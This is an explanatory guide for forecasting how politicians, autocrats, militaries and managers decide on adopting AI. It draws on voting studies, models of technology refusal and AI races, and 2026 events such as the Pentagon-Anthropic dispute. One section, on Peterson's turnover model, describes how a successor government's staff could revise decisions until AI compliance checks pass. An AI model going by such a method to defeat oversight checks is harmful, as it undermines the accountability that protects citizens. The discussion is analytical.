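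Politicians who want to avoid blame usually favour whatever already exists. A mayor whose city has no AI dispatcher for ambulances risks blame by introducing one. Once the city relies on it, the mayor also risks blame by removing it, because people would lose something they have, and so may keep the system even if it performs badly.

Politicians can also misjudge the electoral risk. *Blame avoidance* (Wenzelburger, 2014) reviews evidence that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare, although governments go to great lengths to avoid blame for the cuts. Interviews with political leaders suggested that they respond to the risk they perceive. Voters may also fail to punish the cuts because the efforts to avoid blame work. Either way, the rule should use the politician's own estimates of a and L. A forecaster who uses the true electoral damage instead may expect politicians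 to act more boldly than they will.

### Why most voters don't study AI risk

Politicians would have a strong reason to weigh the dangers of AI correctly if voters did. But a voter gains very little by studying those dangers. Suppose that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and that the better candidate's AI policy would be worth $10,000 more to the voter than the other candidate's. The expected value of knowing which candidate is better is then a tenth of a cent, which is too little to justify an evening of reading.

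The economist Bryan Caplan takes the argument further in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). Since a mistaken political belief does almost no harm to the person who holds it, people can believe whatever feels right or suits their friends, which Caplan calls rational irrationality. Unlike a shopper who has to live with a bad choice of washing machine, a voter who is wrong about AI gets the same government as everyone else.

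The calculation changes if voters care about other people. If the better policy is worth $10,000 to each of 300 million people, the same tiny chance is worth $300,000 to the country, and a voter who cares even a little about strangers has a reason to read up on the policies. Some people do, but most have jobs and many other issues to think about, so they rely on endorsements, party labels and what they can see for themselves, such as an electricity bill.

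### Why voters reward relief and not preparedness

The best-known measurement of how this affects safety spending comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared US government spending on disaster relief and disaster preparedness. Relief pays for damage after a disaster, for example by compensating farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending pays for measures that reduce future damage, such as flood defences and training.

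They combined federal spending records, a database of disaster damage and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for nearly all of the roughly 3,100 US counties. For each county, they added up the damage and the two kinds of spending per person over the three years before each election. They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with the damage and each kind of spending. They controlled for the party's previous vote in the county, the national swing in each year and lasting differences between counties, so they were in effect comparing each county with itself at different elections.

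Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Healy and Malhotra detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending.

Yet a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cut disaster damage in the next by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the increase cost $6.7 million and saved about $49 million, or just over $7 for every dollar spent. Flood defences keep working after the next election, though they wear out. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness is worth about $15 in total, assuming 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on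 relief.

They also tested several explanations:

- If voters gave the credit to the wrong president, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term. They didn't.
- If voters had short memories, spending in the last year before an election should have counted for more. It had about the same effect as spending over three years.
- If voters noticed only big projects, the largest should have won votes. They didn't either.
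- If voters preferred money in their own hands, they should have rewarded direct payments to individuals and ignored relief that went on clearing debris. This is what Healy and Malhotra found.

The $15 is an average, and Healy and Malhotra expect an additional dollar to save less, since governments probably fund the most urgent projects first. The voting result is also open to question because presidents sent more relief to counties that had supported them. The study controls for past votes, but presidents might also have sent more relief to counties where support for them was already rising.

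A shock can change what voters want for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large fall.

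### Whether voters dislike prevention or don't notice it

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure", meaning disaster relief rather than prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that election results show what voters reward, which may not be what they want. They asked 2,932 American adults about their preferences in 2021, and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention before relief, and 20% would put relief first. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

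They then described governors who had or hadn't raised spending on prevention and relief, and told respondents that the money came from higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

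People may claim to be more far-sighted in a survey than they are when they vote. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness. Of the 11 that legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022, 82% passed, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters at those elections. The sample is small, and supporters may have waited for a recent disaster before proposing the measures.

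The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions. The survey told people what the governor had done, and voters on a ballot measure decide the question directly, but in an ordinary presidential election few voters know who paid for a levee. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports another survey that traced opposition to missing or mistaken information, and found that living through a disaster made little difference. Officials may add to the problem by misjudging voters. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. A politician who believes that has no reason to publicise prevention, and so never learns that it is popular.

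For AI, this means a precaution can win votes if people can see it. A law that bars chatbots from romantic conversations with children is easy to explain to voters. A year of extra testing before a hospital starts using a diagnostic tool is harder to explain, and a minister who funds it can expect little credit.

### Leaders who promoted speed

In 2025 many leaders appeared to decide that caution about AI had no political value. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the change through a series of international meetings. In a 2023 code of conduct, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, asked AI developers to test for biological threats. Its 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, but France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, used it to criticise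 "hand-wringing about safety". Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. India called the next summit, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

Kraus's four main reasons are the Trump administration's influence, competition with China, pressure from industry, and AI's growing record of success. The first can't explain everything, because France changed its position earlier. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, and in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Between those dates, the French company Mistral raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former minister from President Macron's party, warned that the Act could kill the company.

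The French reversal counts against the safety-led account. Nobody had shown in those 18 months that general-purpose models were safer than France had thought, and ChatGPT's release had made many people more worried. France did, however, now have a company to lose. But it also had more evidence of AI's benefits by then, which a government that followed society's rule would have taken into account.

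Pushing for faster AI adoption was not an obvious way to win votes. According to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026), a US poll that spring found that 60% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 6% too slowly. Meanwhile, Rachel Reeves, Britain's finance minister, was promising the fastest adoption in the G7, though she admitted there would be "bumps in the road".

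Leaders can ignore a majority that feels mildly about an issue and will vote on something else. Economic growth wins elections, and investors and donors, like the postal unions in Mayhew's example, follow the issue more closely than voters do. Summit statements are also position taking. A leader can drop a word from a communiqué without deploying any system, so a forecaster should give more weight to commitments with a deadline. NATO's 2025 plan, for example, calls for members to adopt new technology within 24 months of identifying a need and to accept some procedural risk in exchange for speed.

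### The 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI was a prominent issue. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Voters can see all three in their own homes, whereas errors in medical or police software are much harder for them to see.

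Campaign groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set out to block state AI laws and punish the lawmakers who promoted them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October these groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, and so did their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

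Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million of spending by the industry's side and $44.4 million by groups that favour safety rules or oppose the power of AI companies. Two of these groups targeted 11 candidates in total, and all 11 lost. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

These results are weaker evidence of the issue's effect on voters than they seem. Many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements, because Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and campaign groups prefer to target opponents who are already vulnerable. The industry's side was also outspent, so its defeats don't show that money has no effect.

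The evidence on voters' motives conflicts too. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concluded that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

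The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. People often agree that an issue matters when a poll names it, and this exit poll asked about AI together with data centres, which affect local bills and land. Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, argues that the public would support a president who took AI's dangers seriously, and cites a poll in which mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by about ten to one. But AI ranks lower when polls ask for the single most important issue. In one such poll, which a commenter cited in reply to Herd, a third of voters named the economy and 7% named immigration, while AI did not register at all. In the same poll, 51% preferred neither party on AI. Herd accepted that few voters now put AI first, but expects job losses or a serious incident to change that quickly, as opinion changed in the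 weeks before the Covid lockdowns.

Politicians may respond to the result whether or not AI caused it. A member of Congress who watched the industry's candidates lose will be warier of its support, and Wenzelburger's interviews suggest that this impression matters more than the actual cause. Mayhew would expect members in danger of losing to respond first, because he observed that they take risks on new issues while safe members keep their old positions. For example, Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington made his name in consumer protection after a narrow win in 1962.

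The midterms made it politically riskier to approve a data centre and probably made a law on children's chatbots more likely. But they give forecasters little reason to expect a county to stop using software to decide which families to investigate, since hardly anyone campaigned on that issue.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the closest thing to the ambulance example, in which a mayor refuses a system that would save lives. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, researchers at Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The researchers have an obvious interest in the result, and the distance is too short to show much about deaths, since American drivers kill roughly one person per 80 million miles. But the evidence suggests fairly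 clearly that driverless taxis are safer, and they are still politically disputed.

New York City gave Waymo a permit in August 2025 to test a few cars with a trained person behind the wheel. The decision carried little political risk, because it let the mayor look modern and took no driver's job. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul, who faced re-election that November, proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis in the state outside New York City. Taxi drivers and transport unions opposed her plan. No new crash data had appeared since her proposal, but she withdrew it in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

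In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle and a study of the effects before any service could start. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, supported the proposal. A human operator might prevent some crashes. Even if it didn't, the requirement would protect drivers' jobs, because it would remove most of the commercial reason for a driverless taxi.

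As with the ambulance dispatchers, the drivers can campaign, but the people whom safer cars would save from a crash don't know that they would otherwise be in one.

Unions don't always win. California's legislature passed Teamsters-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. State agencies decide where driverless taxis may operate in California, and in August 2023 one of them allowed a large expansion in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. The agency's members aren't elected, so drivers couldn't threaten to vote them out, and a forecast based only on local opinion would have been wrong.

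### Whether politicians want only votes

Electoral incentives don't easily explain some of these cases. If leaders simply followed the polls, Reeves would not have promised speed. President Trump can't run for a third term, yet his administration did more than any other to push safety off the agenda. He may have been thinking of his party, his donors or his allies in business, but he may also believe that regulation would let China take the lead. Vance seems to hold a similar view.

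Electoral incentives can't predict a politician's decisions if the forecaster is free to say afterwards that a politician who followed the polls wanted votes and one who defied them wanted donations. A forecaster can avoid this by writing down in advance which groups matter to the politician and what each wants. Another check is whether politicians who are about to retire decide as they did when they still had an election to win. If they do, conviction or party loyalty explains their decisions better than electoral incentives.

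Apparent courage can also be a miscalculation. Mayhew cites research on House Republicans who signed an early petition for Barry Goldwater, the party's losing presidential candidate in 1964. Their vote fell significantly more that year than that of colleagues who hadn't signed, but they seem to have expected the petition to help them.

Safety can still affect the decisions of a politician who is trying to win votes. If voters fear a technology and a politician restricts it to keep their votes, the voters' concern for safety has affected the decision through the election, as it is supposed to in a democracy. When voters' fears match the real risks, forecasts based on safety and forecasts based on politicians' incentives will be the same.

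But voters tend to fear the dangers they can see. Healy and Malhotra contrast neglected flood defences with airport security, which was highly visible after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and on which the government may have spent too much. One filmed crash of a driverless taxi can frighten more people than a thousand ordinary collisions. Most voters will never hear of a faulty risk score that sends the wrong families to court, so it may frighten nobody.

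### What to look up

The first things to establish are the date of the politician's next election, including any primary, and whether the politician can stand again. A system is attractive to a politician if it will show results before polling day and could fail only afterwards. If it would cause disruption in the spring before an autumn vote, the politician is likely to delay it, however good the evidence for it.

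The next step is to find out whose gains would be visible. If a company promises 500 jobs in a named town, a politician can open the new site, but lower error rates across a whole health service provide no similar event. If the benefit is preventing harm, it also helps to check whether anyone plans to publicise it.

Organised opponents are usually easy to find because they testify at hearings, endorse candidates and report their campaign spending. Their motive matters as well as their size. A union that wants job guarantees may accept a deal, and residents who object to a data centre's electricity use may have no view on what its computers do.

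Finally, a forecaster can check the law or contract to see who must approve the system and could therefore be blamed if something went wrong. If it is the mayor, the mayor is likely to be cautious where failures would be visible. If an appointed commission or an agency in another city decides, the mayor can complain about the system while it operates, and the forecast depends on what the officials who run that body stand to lose.

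## How to judge what a government gains or loses in power

A government can lose power in an election, but protesters or a rival faction can also overthrow it, and another state can defeat it in war. If a technology changes the chance of any of these, a forecaster should count that effect in g, the private gain from adoption in the decider's rule. For a ruler who faces no real election, the effect on the risk of overthrow or defeat may outweigh everything else in the rule.

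### Why a ruler may refuse a useful technology

Britain industrialised early in the nineteenth century, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed railways and factories that would have made their countries richer. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) attribute the difference to how rulers expected industry to affect their power. They consider the more familiar explanation, that landowners would have lost money, insufficient because landowners who kept their power could have taxed the new industries to cover their losses. Landowners could not do this if industrialists or revolutionary workers replaced them.

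The model has four steps:

1. A ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that costs nothing and multiplies the country's output by α.
2. Chance determines how costly it would be to replace the ruler.
3. Citizens keep or replace the ruler. A ruler who falls gets nothing from then on, and the successor always adopts the technology.
4. Whoever is in power taxes output.

Adoption makes citizens richer and so less eager to replace the ruler. But it also causes turbulence, because it can enrich rival groups or bring discontented workers together in places the army has never had to watch. The average cost of replacing the ruler is μ after adoption and γμ after a refusal, where γ is at least 1. The ruler survives with probability ½ + μ after adopting and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after refusing, both limited to the range 0 to 1. The last term appears because citizens know that a successor would adopt,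 which gives them a reason to replace a ruler who refuses.

The ruler multiplies each chance of survival by the output that would be left to tax, and picks the larger result. Suppose that the technology raises output by 10% and that γ is 3:

| Ruler's advantage over challengers (μ) | Survives after adopting | Survives after refusing | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
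| None (0) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| Some (0.1) | 60% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.70 | Refuse |
| Overwhelming (0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

A ruler who faces strong competition adopts new technology because citizens would otherwise turn to someone who will. A fully secure ruler also adopts it, because the turbulence it causes poses no threat. The ruler in the middle row refuses because adoption would erode an advantage they hold.

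Rulers are more likely to refuse a new technology if they draw large incomes from the old order, as Russian landowners did from serfs, because they would lose those incomes along with their power. The risk of invasion makes them more willing to adopt if falling behind would increase it. Suppose the ruler in the middle row has an 80% chance of avoiding invasion without the technology and an 88% chance with it. Adopting is then worth 0.58 and refusing 0.56, so this ruler now adopts.

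Russia fits this pattern. It built only one railway line in the thirty-year reign of Nikolai I, and started a large programme after losing the Crimean War. But Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of such cases speculative, and it is easy to describe a ruler as secure or insecure after seeing what the ruler did. A forecaster should therefore judge a government's security before looking at its technology policy, using evidence such as recent coup attempts or the size of protests.

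The technology in this model harms only the ruler. So when an insecure government refuses an AI system, that is weak evidence for the safety-led account, even if officials say safety is the reason.

The model also assumes that adoption never makes a ruler harder to remove, which is doubtful for AI. A chatbot that helps citizens organise may weaken a ruler, but software that recognises faces in a crowd may make a ruler harder to remove. If it does, even the ruler in the middle row has a strong incentive to adopt it.

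### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition to keep control. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats that occurred between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government procurement contracts for purchases from companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 by police and other public security agencies.

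The study compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely figures typically vary), public security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter. One standard deviation of unrest is large, about 18 events, because a few places have most of the unrest, so one small protest would barely change a forecast.

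Unrest and purchases might have a common cause, such as an economic boom that brings both labour disputes and tax revenue. The result held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for local output, population and government revenue. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest but rose sharply just after it.

Their main test of whether unrest causes purchases used the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted local unrest, given whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest that the weather helped to explain also raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on how the computer randomly divides the data. The median across 100 divisions was 0.24, so 0.24 is a better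 guide.

The events included demands for aid and threats of boycotts as well as protests, and the pattern was similar for each type, so protecting people from riots seems unlikely to be the police's only motive for buying AI. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, and after buying AI they hired fewer officers and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. These changes suggest that they meant to use the software rather than buy it for show.

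The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Favourable weather usually brings more unrest, but the increase was about a quarter smaller in prefectures with one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. This part of the evidence is weaker because the software wasn't assigned at random, and prefectures that bought more of it may have differed in other ways.

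Beraja and colleagues infer the political motive from the timing of purchases, since no contract states it. They did not measure mistaken identifications or wrongful arrests, so their results don't show whether officials considered such harms and accepted them. They also don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

The study covers one technology in one country, so it can't show whether a democracy would respond to unrest in the same way. Courts, journalists and opposition parties might make the same purchase politically risky there. It also can't show that a poorer autocracy would have the money or the trained staff. Companies that won these contracts were more likely to start exporting, which makes the technology easier for other governments to obtain. But a forecaster needs evidence that a particular government wants it and can run it.

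### What the next government inherits

A government may adopt AI for harmless reasons and then lose office to people with other plans for it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this risk. In the model, a government inherits safeguards, such as independent reviewers and fast appeals, and decides how much of its administration to run through AI. A successor then takes over the system and, with some probability, wants to escape democratic control.

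Peterson gives the example of a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In an ordinary agency, the leader must persuade many officials, and any of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. If the agency relies on AI to check whether decisions follow the rules, the leader's staff can revise a decision until it passes, then use what they learned in the next case.

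In the simplest version of the model, the chance that such a successor succeeds while appearing to follow the rules is

1 − exp(−(v + w × x × s))

Here x is the scale of AI use, s is how standardised the checks are, v is the vulnerability that exists anyway, and w is how easily insiders can exploit the checks. Better safeguards lower v and w. With invented values of 0.05 for v and 0.5 for w, the chance is 12% if x and s are both 0.4, and 31% if both are 0.8. Scale and standardisation tend to rise together, because human reviewers can't examine millions of cases one by one.

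Standardisation also produces good records, which make open abuse easier to detect. Early on, this benefit can outweigh the danger of making checks more predictable to insiders. Later improvements deter less additional abuse but continue to make the checks more predictable.

Pressure to cut costs or delays leads the government to expand its use of AI in administration. Peterson argues that safeguards lag behind because they often need new laws, independent staff and secure funding, which governments tend to provide only after a scandal. Once the pressure eases, a later government may reverse only part of the expansion, because a full reversal would require rebuilding the services that depend on AI.

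Peterson assumes the lag and has no data on how often it occurs. The government in the model acts in good faith and weighs the danger to democracy, but it may still expand AI administration because the gains in capacity are large. A forecaster who sees AI administration grow faster than its safeguards therefore can't conclude that the government doesn't care about the danger. But the model gives a reason to doubt promises of later safeguards, especially if those safeguards have no budget or legal basis when the system starts.

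### Why rivals may take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and k and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

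A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning, but also the chance of disaster if it wins. If nobody knows any team's capability, n teams settle on a safety level of k/(en), or on full safety if that figure is above 1. More rivals lead to less safety because a team with many rivals will probably lose, and the extra danger from its own project matters only if it wins. The advantage of moving slightly ahead stays the same as rivals are added.

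With k at 1.5, the formulas in the model give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Knowing their own capabilities raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If all teams' capabilities are public, the leader can be careful when it is far ahead, but cuts safety when the runner-up is close.

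There are exceptions. If enmity is low, the risk can be smaller when teams know every team's capability than when they know only their own, as the last two rows show. More rivals can also reduce the risk if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

This model describes teams developing AI, not deploying it. It assumes that the race ends when one team builds the AI and that a disaster is equally bad for all of them. But an army that deploys a targeting system can withdraw it after a failure or learn from another army's mistakes, and people outside the contest may suffer most of the harm. The percentages therefore don't apply to armies, though a forecaster can still use the model as a reason to expect less caution when hostility grows or the nearest rival catches up.

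### The US military's AI strategy

The US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, said in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that an AI system behaves as people intend. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued the memorandum alongside two others and promoted the plan in a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

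Hegseth's orders change what officials gain by adopting AI and lose by delaying it:

- The department should be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models.
- A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that aren't in statute. Hegseth names testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles.
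- Leaders of the main projects must show progress every month, and the department will measure how fast they deploy.
- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.
- New contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", and officials have 180 days to introduce that wording.

The memorandum requires measurements of speed, use and effect on missions, but not of accidents or errors. An officer who delays a system to test it will look slow in the monthly figures, and no figure will show the failures the tests prevented.

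Hegseth weighs one risk against another, as someone following society's rule would. Delay could mean that American soldiers die because an enemy has better AI. But he estimates neither risk in the memorandum, and he applies the same judgement to office software and weapons, although an error in a weapon can do far more harm.

The race model only partly explains the memorandum. Hegseth writes that the US military must build on its lead over its adversaries, but in the model, a team that knows it is well ahead can be safe and still win. He may think the lead is small or expect it to disappear. He may also be using the idea of a race to overcome resistance inside his department.

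That resistance suggests that caution or inertia had been holding adoption back. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. They also describe plans to put commercial models on its classified and unclassified networks, including Grok, which evidently was not ruled out by its "MechaHitler" episode.

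Orders and plans still don't show what soldiers use, so a forecaster should look for systems that have reached military units and for requirements that the board has waived.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" matters because AI companies often restrict what customers may do with their models. In 2026 the Pentagon disputed such restrictions with Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

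The government could simply have bought another company's model. Instead, it labelled Anthropic a risk to the national-security supply chain, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked those measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

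On 25 September, Anthropic lost a separate, narrower case before the federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) describes the decision as upholding the company's exclusion from military contracts.

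The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected governments and the law should set limits on military force, and many people would prefer that to leaving it to a company's terms of use. Even a government that wanted to use AI carefully might object to a supplier's veto, so the dispute is better evidence that the Pentagon wanted control than that it was indifferent to harm.

But the measures against Anthropic went further than the Pentagon needed to control its own purchases. They also made it riskier for every other supplier to refuse. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals decision could make contractors warier of publicising their disputes with the department. If so, forecasters will learn less from companies' public complaints. They also should not assume that a supplier's published restrictions will keep its model out of weapons, and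 the contract is a better guide where it is public.

### Why armed forces also want reliable systems

A military can lose a battle because its equipment fails. A commenter in *AI arms race*, on the forum LessWrong, objected to the race model on similar grounds, arguing that development teams have a reason to be safe in at least some respects because their systems have to work in the real world. Soldiers also don't want to be shot by their own drones, and commanders usually learn quickly when that happens.

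Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the armed forces should hold AI to the safety standards that already apply to other military systems. Under one of these, MIL-STD-882, engineers must eliminate hazards where possible, reduce the rest, and compare the remaining risk with an acceptable threshold. Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that unreliable AI would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit, so abandoning the standards to beat China could leave the United States weaker.

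Rivalry between states evidently doesn't rule out safety limits. The United States developed its methods of risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in daily life.

But Starr's limit was for power stations, which generate electricity for the public in peacetime. He also observed that military organisations and autocracies give more weight to preserving the institution or regime than to protecting individuals. His work therefore gives more support to the argument that armed forces should keep the standards than to a prediction that they will. A military standard is not a statute, so Hegseth's board could presumably waive it.

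Self-interest should make armed forces most careful about failures that hurt their own side and show up in training. It protects foreign civilians less, because their deaths may be hard to trace to a faulty system. It also gives armed forces less reason to be careful with systems they will use only in a major war, because officers may have changed jobs several times before anyone discovers that the system doesn't work.

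### Whether security-minded restraint counts as safety

Governments also restrict AI, citing security. In 2026 the US government ordered limits on foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models. The order is evidence that states in a race don't always push for more deployment, since it gives up foreign customers and makes the models less useful abroad.

Whether such an order follows from concern for safety depends on whose losses officials count. Society's rule counts harm to everyone, including foreigners. A government might instead count only harm to its own citizens, or only damage to its own power. All three approaches can lead a government to keep a model that is good at cyberattacks away from a hostile army, so we can't tell from that decision which approach it follows.

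How the government uses the same model at home is more informative. If officials test it before their own agencies use it, and limit uses that could hurt foreigners or political opponents, they are giving something up for the sake of safety. If they keep it from other countries but let their own intelligence services use it without similar checks, they are probably protecting an advantage.

The US government resisted limits on its own use of Anthropic's models and imposed limits on their use by foreigners. Both decisions increase its control over who can use a powerful technology. Concern about misuse explains the second decision well but not the first. Two decisions are a small sample, and different officials may have made them for different reasons.

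A forecaster should therefore treat export restrictions as evidence of how dangerous or valuable officials think a system is, but not as evidence that the same officials will hesitate to use it. Officials who believe a model could cripple an enemy's power grid have reason both to keep it from others and to want it themselves.

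## How to judge what a manager gains or loses by adopting

Managers usually make decisions about AI on behalf of others, such as shareholders, a hospital trust or a city, and what helps the manager may not help the organisation. Suppose an AI project has a 60% chance of earning a company $10 million and a 40% chance of losing it $5 million. It earns $4 million on average, so a shareholder whose money is spread over many companies would want it. But a manager who might get a modest bonus if it succeeds and lose their only job if it fails may prefer not to propose it.

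A manager can also gain from adopting AI when the company doesn't. For example, a manager who expects to move to a bigger company in two years gains from launching an AI system now, even if most of its costs come in the third year.

In the decider's rule, a manager's private gain (g) and possible loss (L) depend largely on what bosses, boards and future employers think of the manager. They can't observe ability directly, so they judge it from decisions and results, and by comparing managers with one another.

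### Failing alone and failing together

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager who cares about reputation can do best by copying another manager's investment, even with good private information against it. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out their model in formulas. It has four steps:

1. Some managers are able and some aren't, and nobody knows which are which, including the managers.
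2. Two managers each get private information about the same investment. Able managers see part of the truth, so two able managers see the same thing. The others see noise.
3. The first manager decides, and the second sees that decision before making their own.
4. Everyone learns whether the investment was a good one, and revises their opinion of both managers.

Suppose two hospital managers are considering the same AI tool for reading X-rays. Half of all managers are able, able managers' information is right 80% of the time, and the others' is right half the time. If observers believe that each manager acted on their own information, the formulas give these chances that the second manager is able:

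| Second manager's decision | Proves right | Proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

When two managers make the same wrong choice, their reputations barely suffer, because the same evidence could have misled two able people. A manager who is wrong alone suffers badly. A manager also gets less credit for being right alone than for being right along with the other, because two able managers would have had the same information, so a disagreement suggests that at least one of them isn't able.

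Suppose the first manager bought the tool and the second manager's own trial went badly. The two pieces of information cancel out, leaving an even chance that the tool is good. Refusing it gives the second manager an average reputation of 33%, and buying it gives just over 55%, so the second manager buys it despite the bad trial.

If observers work out that the second manager is copying, they learn nothing from the choice, and their estimate stays at 50%. That is still better for the manager than the 33% a dissenter can expect if observers take dissent as a sign of contrary information.

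In a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that, except in special cases, managers can herd even if the able ones don't share the same information. The first manager's decision is evidence about which result is likelier, and a later manager who wants to look able will want to back that result.

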